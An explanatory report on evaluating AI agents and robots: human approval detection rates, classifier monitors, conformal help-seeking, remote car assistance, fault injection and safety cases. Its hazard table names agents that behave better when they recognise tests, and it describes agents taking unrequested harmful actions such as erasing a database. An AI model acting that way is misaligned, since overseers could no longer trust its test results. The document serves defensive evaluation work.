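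|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 4 hours |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 31 hours |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 83 hours |

The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all the dangerous commands, so the false-alarm rate matters too, but Anthropic doesn't give one for the testers or the classifier in this experiment.

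Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

### How supervision changes with experience

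Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how people supervise agents in practice. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies run agents on Claude. Claude itself judged how risky each call was, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person was involved. Anthropic could not link these calls into whole tasks, so it also studied complete Claude Code sessions.

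Claude judged 0.8% of the calls to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all the calls, but this is an upper limit because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.

New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but move from approving each action to monitoring it and stepping in.

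The data fit this explanation, but they do not show that monitoring catches more harm. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so the interruption rate does not measure how often users detect harm. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

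The figures come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Anthropic could not reliably tell real actions from tests, and suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations. The 0.8% share of irreversible actions also depends on how many small steps a task contains. If an agent reads 199 files and then makes one irreversible payment in every task, only 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, even though every task ends with one.

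Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

### Asking for help at a chosen error rate

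An evaluator can use statistics to decide when an agent should ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the robot asks for help often enough to stay within it.

In KnowNo, when a person says "place the bowl in the microwave", a language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option from 0 to 1. Language models can give wrong options high scores, so KnowNo calibrates the scores with a method called conformal prediction before using them to decide whether to act.

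For the calibration, people label the correct option in *N* example scenarios. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. For each example, the software calculates

$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(\text{correct option in example } i)$$

where *f* is the model's score. A large value means that the model gave the correct option little support. The software sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ as the limit $\hat{q}$. In a new scenario, it keeps every option that scores at least $1-\hat{q}$. If one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

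With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, the limit is the 341st value. If that value is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 0.20. A plastic bowl at 0.55 and a metal one at 0.30 would both remain, so the robot would ask which to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the scores might be 0.93 and 0.03, and the robot would go ahead.

The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples. The scenario's value is then equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking, so there is at least a 341/401 chance, or 85%, that it is no larger than the limit and the correct option stays on the list. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, though a poor model will ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues set a slightly stricter limit, so that the target holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples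 collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score across the sequence.

They tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023:

| Task | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with help | Task completed by a robot that never asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

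The robots met both targets for choosing a correct plan, but they completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot grasps the object. A simpler rule that reached the same planning success needed help in every sorting trial and in 81% of the kitchen trials. Ren and colleagues also tested the planner with GPT-3.5 in place of PaLM 2, without running the robot. It still met its kitchen target but asked for help 86% of the time.

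The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change after calibration. If new scientists join the laboratory and use abbreviations that were not in the calibration examples, the correct option might fall below the limit in 40% of requests instead of 15%. The agent would not ask for help more often, and might confidently act on the wrong option. Evaluators therefore have to keep labelling recent requests and recalibrate when the error rate rises.

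Even in stable conditions, the guarantee is only an average. If 5% of requests involve a fire hazard, the robot could choose wrongly in all of them and still meet an 85% success target. A very low error rate also requires many examples. If the target error rate *ε* is below 1/(*N* + 1), the calculated position lies beyond the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask. With 400 examples, this happens for any target error rate below about 0.25%. A target of one error in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled examples.

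KnowNo also assumes that the person gives the right answer. If the robot asks in a share *a* of cases and the person is wrong in a share *e* of those, then

$$P(\text{correct plan}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon - a\,e$$

If the kitchen robot asks for help 67% of the time and the person answering is wrong 10% of the time, the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 78%.

### Remote help for driverless cars

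On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. The query was relevant and well timed, so a test that scored only the car's requests for help would have counted this as a success.

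Waymo says its cars can reject advice from remote staff. The other companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned about remote help in 2026 also assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, argues that the school bus incident casts doubt on these claims. A car that asks for help because it cannot identify the signals may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Evaluators can measure this risk by sending remote staff recorded requests with known answers, at realistic speed, and by giving the car wrong answers in simulation.

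Some companies let staff drive their robotaxis remotely. Baidu's Apollo Go uses a remote driver when a car needs assistance, according to Stanford CIS, and Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes in which a Tesla remote operator was driving. The cars hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, a construction barricade at 9 and a tree stump at 2. These reports show that remote intervention can cause a crash, but not how often, because Tesla does not disclose how many interventions went well.

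None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles receive help. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and May Mobility argued that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. May Mobility is partly right. In 2023, Cruise told Gizmodo that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, with a session every four to five miles. But the cars often opened a session before they were certain to need help, so a company with more cautious software could have a higher rate. This is a reason to also publish the share of sessions in which a person changed what the vehicle did, which Markey had asked for, rather than to publish nothing.

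Staffing puts a rough upper limit on the share of Waymo's cars that can receive remote help at once. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. If each worker helps one car at a time, the limit is 2.3% when all the cars are on the road and 4.7% when only half are.

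Response time is also hard to establish. Companies mostly report latency, the delay in the connection. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, but the person may take much longer to look at the scene and decide. Delay matters more when the person is driving the car remotely. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in that time.

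Response times can also rise sharply when many cars need help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. The company suspended its service 55 minutes later. That day its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though dark signals did not cause all of them.

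For example, if 70 workers each need 20 seconds per request, they can answer 210 requests a minute. When 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, only 50 requests arrive per minute. But if 800 cars each ask after every two minutes of driving, the workers cannot keep up, and each car would wait almost two minutes for every answer, even if the workers helped nobody else. Evaluators should therefore test remote assistance in a simulated blackout or flood as well as on an ordinary day. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

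California's April 2026 autonomous vehicle rules set standards for remote staff (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). They also require operators to respond to calls from police, firefighters and other first responders within 30 seconds (Assembly Magazine, 2026), but this limit does not apply to requests from the cars.

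### Counting assisted successes

Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that remote helpers are drivers in practice, whatever companies call them. Whether or not they count as drivers, a vehicle's safety record depends on both its software and these helpers. If a company doubled its fleet without hiring more of them, its record could change even with the same software.

The KnowNo sorting robot completed 74% of its tasks, but people helped in 92% of the trials, so it succeeded without help in at most 8%. Someone who saw only the 74% figure might buy the robot to replace a worker, even though it would need a person nearby almost all the time.

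The same goes for a commercial robot that a person can take over remotely (teleoperation). Suppose a warehouse robot packs 600 items an hour, and a remote operator takes over for 12 of them, for 40 seconds each. All 600 items get packed, but the robot packs only 98% of them by itself and uses 8 minutes of the operator's time per hour. One operator could look after at most seven such robots, and fewer in practice because some requests would overlap. To work out what the robot will cost, a buyer needs to know both how often it succeeds unaided and how much operator time it uses per hour.

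### When a checkpoint cannot work

A person can stop a harmful action only if there is time to notice the problem, decide what to do and send the command:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second reaches a glass 30 centimetres away in 0.3 seconds, before most people could press a button. A truck at 65 miles per hour travels about 15 metres during half a second of network delay, before the remote worker can start to react. When people can't intervene in time, the equipment needs its own protection, such as a force limit or automatic braking. A person can still approve the plan in advance, as an operator does for some scripts in the trapped-ion experiment.

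Interrupting an agent is more useful when harm builds up slowly. A scientist who noticed the laboratory agent's second unnecessary order of pipette tips could prevent the other 370.

A checkpoint also fails if the approval request does not show what the action will do. The Prisma command that erased a website's database looked like a comparison, so a careful reviewer could have approved it. The agent's own explanation may not help, because an agent that misunderstands a command will describe it wrongly. The reviewer should instead see the action's effects as calculated by separate software, such as the number of rows a command would delete.

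Sometimes a reviewer doesn't know what the user meant. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent listed the copies on a shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A reviewer other than the user might see nothing wrong with that command.

### Fewer checkpoints or every irreversible action

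Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people mainly need to be able to intervene. The experiment with the testers supports the claim about approval. Being able to intervene is enough for a coding agent whose edits a user can reverse, but not for a bank transfer that settles in seconds.

There is also an economic case for approving irreversible actions, even with poor reviewers. Take a reviewer who costs 60 dollars an hour, or 25 cents per 15-second review, and suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. With a detection rate of 13.6%, each review prevents the following average loss:

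- If a harmful action ruins samples worth 50,000 dollars: 0.001 × 0.136 × 50,000 = 6.80 dollars
- If it wastes a plate worth 20 dollars: 0.001 × 0.136 × 20 = about 0.3 cents

Reviewing the first kind of action is well worth 25 cents, and would be even if the detection rate were 5%. Reviewing the second kind wastes money, even before counting the cost of false alarms. It also does harm if the extra prompts tire the reviewer, who then misses the action that ruins the samples.

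In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of requests were irreversible. At that rate, a scientist who reviewed only the 8 irreversible requests in every 1,000 could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes, instead of spending more than four hours on all 1,000. The scientist would also see each one before getting tired. People seem to engage more with larger decisions, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of permission prompts. But users probably reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, so the rejections do not show that people are good at finding dangerous plans.

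This arrangement depends on sorting the requests correctly, because nobody will review a harmful action that the software has labelled reversible. Some of Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels probably marked actions as reversible when they were not, so developers should send doubtful cases to a person.

Every transfer of liquid in a laboratory uses something up, so requiring approval for every irreversible action would bring back the 1,000 approval prompts. It makes more sense to require approval only when an action is hard to undo and a mistake would have serious consequences, such as using the last of a patient's sample, and to leave the rest to automated checks and spending limits. Similarly, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

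Automated screening can keep the number of approval prompts low. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find a safer way to continue, and the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats. These figures measure convenience, but a developer would also need to know how many harmful actions the classifier lets through.

The evaluator should measure how well people review whatever actions the developer sends them. The evaluator can plant dangerous requests among the real ones, as in Anthropic's experiment, and make sure that approving one has no effect. If a reviewer catches 15 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 33% to 67%. The rate in ordinary work may be lower than in the test, because a reviewer who expects a planted request every day is likely to read more carefully than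 one who sees a real danger once a year.

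## Combining the methods into a case for deployment

A developer who has run simulations, dry runs, real trials and a staged rollout still has to decide whether the agent may do a particular job. The developer can't decide this just by adding up the good results, because each method covers different hazards and several methods may depend on the same mistaken assumption.

### Working backwards from the harm

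A hazard analysis starts with the harmful outcomes that would matter. For each one, the developer lists the actions that could lead to it, then looks for a method that could detect or prevent each action.

Suppose the worst outcome for the laboratory is losing the last of a patient's sample. A technician might put the sample plate where the buffer solution usually stands and forget to update the inventory. The agent would then write a protocol that draws buffer from that position, and the robot would pipette the sample into 96 wells. The digital twin would not detect the mistake, because it takes plate positions from the inventory. A barcode scan just before the run would stop the robot.

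The same analysis for the agent's other work gives a table like this one:

| Harmful outcome | Action that leads to it | Methods that can stop it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last of a sample is gone | The robot draws from the wrong plate | Barcode scan, human approval | A tube that someone labelled wrongly before it reached the robot |
| The arm hits an instrument or a person | The agent sends a plate into a closed machine | Digital twin, force limit on the arm | A machine without force sensors |
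| A false result looks valid | The tips carry liquid between wells | Trials with dye and water, control wells | A reagent that has lost only part of its activity |
| A reaction releases toxic gas | The agent combines incompatible reagents | A list of forbidden combinations, expert approval | A combination that is not on the list and that the expert does not recognise |
| The laboratory wastes money | The agent repeats an order | Spending limit, request labels | Bad purchases within the limit |
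| The agent acts differently on real work | It recognises tests and behaves better in them | Limits on its powers | No method here measures this reliably |
| A wrong result affects a patient months later | A scientist trusts the agent's analysis | None | The whole hazard, because every test ends too early |

The last column is the most useful part of the table. The laboratory can sometimes close a gap by limiting what the robot can do, for instance by keeping irreplaceable samples in a freezer it cannot reach. If the laboratory leaves a gap open, the table should name the person who accepted the risk.

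### Checks that miss the same errors

Suppose the twin, a preview of the protocol and a human reviewer each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same actions, 10% still do, so the second and third checks add nothing.

Most real combinations fall in between. Let *m* be the miss rate of each check and *s* the share of harmful actions that all three miss for a common reason. If the remaining misses are independent, then

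$$P(\text{all three miss}) = s + (1-s)\left(\frac{m-s}{1-s}\right)^3$$

| Share in the common blind spot | Share that gets past all three checks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

A shared blind spot that covers only 1% of harmful actions makes the combined miss rate about ten times as high as it would be if the checks missed independently. A fourth check with the same blind spot would lower the rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%. A barcode scanner with the same 10% miss rate would lower it to about 0.11%, provided its misses were independent of the other checks' misses.

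In the example of the misplaced plate, the common cause is the inventory. The twin loads its virtual deck from it, the preview prints "buffer" because the inventory lists buffer there, and the reviewer reads the preview. The protocol passes all three checks, and their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want every agent to query one digital twin as the "single source of truth", so that a new safety rule reaches all agents at once. But one wrong entry in a shared record can also introduce the same error into every agent and every check. At least one check should therefore examine the bench directly, with a scanner, a camera or a scale.

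Checks can also miss the same errors because those errors are hard for all of them to detect. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the classifier let 116 commands through. Testers would have caught about 16 of these if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, but they caught 6.

### Measuring the overlap

Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors and recording which checks catch them. The laboratory could swap two plates of coloured water, enter a false stock level, delay a sensor reading or change a volume in a protocol. It should run each fault through every check, even after one has caught it, to learn whether the others would catch it too.

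Suppose the evaluator injects 200 faults, and the twin, the preview and the reviewer each miss 20. If the misses were independent, the chance of any fault getting past all three would be about 18%. If 14 get past, the measured combined miss rate is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 11%. The evaluator can also use those 14 faults to decide what to fix. If 12 of them were swapped plates, the laboratory needs a scanner more than a better simulator.

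Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, used fault injection to compare two planners for a simulated robot arm, one based on the language model Llama 3 and the other an ordinary script. Both attempted the same 60 trials, each with outdated sensor data, a slipping grip, a target out of reach, or a slipping grip and outdated data together. The two planners failed exactly the same 27 trials. If their failures had been independent, about 12 would have coincided. Keeping the script as a backup for the language model would therefore have given no extra protection against these faults.

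The test produced part of this overlap. In fifteen of the shared failures, the arm could not reach the target, so no planner could have succeeded. Joy also used the same random seeds for both planners. The study covers only one simple task, but it shows why an evaluator should count joint failures instead of multiplying separate failure rates. In other trials, Joy corrupted the language model's written plans, and a format check rejected them before they reached the arm. The check prevented unsafe movements, but the robot completed none of those tasks.

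Showing directly that fewer than 0.1% of harmful actions get past all the checks requires injecting about 3,000 faults and having at least one check catch each of them. Injected faults are also limited to those someone has thought of, and their proportions may differ from those in ordinary work.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The laboratory might claim that the robot will not use a patient's sample without a scientist's approval. The evidence might be that the scanner stopped the robot in all 60 trials with swapped plates, which supports a miss rate below about 5%. The argument is that the robot can only draw from plates on its deck, that the scanner reads every plate there, and that the software blocks the use of sample plates without approval.

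The argument can be wrong even when the evidence is right. For example, if a technician can put a plate on the deck after the scan, the 60 trials are still valid but the claim is false. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo assesses the credibility of the argument and of the evidence separately, which helps expose this kind of mistake.

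A safety case also needs conditions under which each claim lapses:

| Claim | Evidence | The claim lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot spend more than 500 dollars a week | The card company refused every test payment above the limit | The agent gains another way to pay |
| The robot does not use patient samples without approval | The scanner caught all 60 swapped plates | Staff change the labels or the layout of the deck, or the scanner misses a plate |
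| Faulty protocols ruin fewer than 1% of plates | The agent filled 300 plates with dye and water without an error | The model, prompt, tools or liquids change, or errors become more frequent |

The main standard for safety cases of this kind is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600. It covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, and lists topics that a safety case has to address. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". It sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so the developer has to choose and defend both. The standard also doesn't cover how well people supervise a machine. A laboratory that relies on a scientist to approve requests would get little guidance on that scientist's detection rate, which may be the weakest part of its case.

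Aurora has published the structure of the safety case for its trucks. The company picks the claims relevant to each use from a common framework and assigns each one to a team to gather evidence. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for trucks with an operator on board, almost 500 for trucks without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. Removing the operator more than doubled the number of claims, even though those about hiring and training operators no longer applied.

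Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that when a truck fails a requirement, the company fixes the problem, reduces the risk, or has a board of senior leaders accept it. The report also describes how Aurora reconstructed fatal crashes involving human-driven trucks on its route between Dallas and Houston. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the truck that started the crash, and in simulation it avoided all 29. If those crashes were a random sample of similar ones and the simulation were perfect, the result would support a failure rate below about 10%. This is useful evidence that the software avoids common human errors, but it cannot reveal errors that only the software would make.

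### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to deploy in a given way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

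OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the company's safeguards at each stage from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model begins in an isolated research environment, moves to use by staff, and then goes to the public. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a review, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff start using the model, it has access to the internet and the company's source code, so its own behaviour matters more.

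These reviews resemble Aurora's separate cases for trucks with and without an operator. The laboratory still needs its own case, because a review of a general-purpose model cannot cover the laboratory's pipettes, payment card or sample freezer.

### Rules for robot makers

Robot makers also have to meet machinery rules. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. The first requires makers to design the robot safely, reduce the remaining risks and give users the information they need (ANSI). Its revision includes clearer requirements for safety functions and new ones for cybersecurity and for robots that work beside people (The Robot Report). The second part covers the complete installation, from integrating the robot with other equipment to taking it out of service (ISO, 2025).

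The published scope of the first part excludes medical, service and consumer robots, and it does not mention controllers that are general-purpose models. But according to the equipment maker IDEC, the revised standard counts the task program as part of the machine, so an agent that writes a new protocol for every experiment could be changing the machine each time, after the engineers have finished assessing its risks. One solution is to assess the full range of movements that the reviewed commands allow, and have separate software block everything else.

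IBF Solutions reports that, since 7 September 2026, the European Union has presumed that robots whose makers follow both parts meet the safety requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation is due to replace on 20 January 2027. The regulation does address some learned controllers. It requires makers to keep machines with self-evolving, autonomous control within a defined task and space, and to ensure that people can correct them at any time. An outside body must assess safety components that evolve through machine learning.

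The regulation does not mention general-purpose models by name either. A language model with fixed weights may not count as self-evolving. If it only chooses the next task while separate equipment limits force and speed, it may not count as a safety component. The laboratory could then satisfy the machinery rules without showing that the model makes good choices.

### What survives an update

A new model, prompt or tool does not invalidate all the evidence, because some of it concerns the laboratory and not the agent:

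| Evidence | New model | New prompt | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card company refuses large payments | Survives | Survives | Test again if the tool can spend money |
| Measured weights and sizes in the twin | Survive | Survive | Measure any new equipment |
| Agreement between the twin and the robot | Repeat some paired trials | Repeat a few | Repeat for tasks that use the tool |
| The agent's error rate | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again for tasks that the tool affects |
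| The agent's threshold for asking for help | Recalibrate | Recalibrate | Recalibrate |
| The reviewer's detection rate | Check again, because the errors may look different | Check again if the agent's explanations change | Check again for the new kind of request |

Evidence about limits that the agent cannot change lasts longest, which is another reason to prefer such limits to evidence of good behaviour.

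The laboratory also has to know when an update happens. Aurora records the version of every piece of software and allows only tested combinations onto its trucks. A laboratory that uses a model over the internet should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. Otherwise, the provider could replace the model while the safety case still describes the old one.

Regression tests rerun saved cases after a change. The laboratory could run 300 old requests and all its injected faults through the twin overnight, at little cost. It should compare the results case by case, because the old and new models could each fail 6 of 300 cases, but the new model's 6 could all be cases that the old one handled, including one with a patient's sample.

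A few real trials can then detect a large decline. Twenty trials would have about a 99% chance of including at least one failure if the new model ruined 20% of plates, but only an 18% chance if it ruined 1%. Saved cases are also weak tests of new abilities, and they become less informative if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes them. Evaluators should keep some cases secret and add recent ones, for example by deployment simulation. After a major change, the agent should also return to an earlier stage of the rollout.

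### The danger of paperwork

Critics of safety cases fear that people will write them to justify a decision they have already made, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that work on it had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe.

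UL 4600 allows the same problem. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team do the technical assessment. The developer doesn't have to publish anything. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman says that when an assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

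An outside audit helps, but it also has limits. In 2026, Edge Case announced that it had spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case and found it well structured and actively maintained. Edge Case itself chose which claims to examine, which is a strength. But Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no influence over its reports. The audit also covered only a sample of the claims. If 5 of 500 claims were unsound, a random sample of 50 would have a 59% chance of including none of them.

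Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one makes specific predictions that can be proved wrong before anyone gets hurt. Aurora, for example, tracks how often its trucks brake hard. Hard braking may prevent a crash, but a rising rate could mean something has changed, so the company investigates.

The laboratory could do the same with its scanner. Suppose its safety case assumes that staff misplace one plate in 1,000, and the scanner finds three misplaced plates among the first 500. If the assumption were right, three or more would turn up only about 1.4% of the time. Even though no sample has been lost, the laboratory should suspend the claim and find out why plates are misplaced. This works only if the person who can suspend the agent does not depend on the project's success, and if the laboratory has agreed in advance what result will stop the work.
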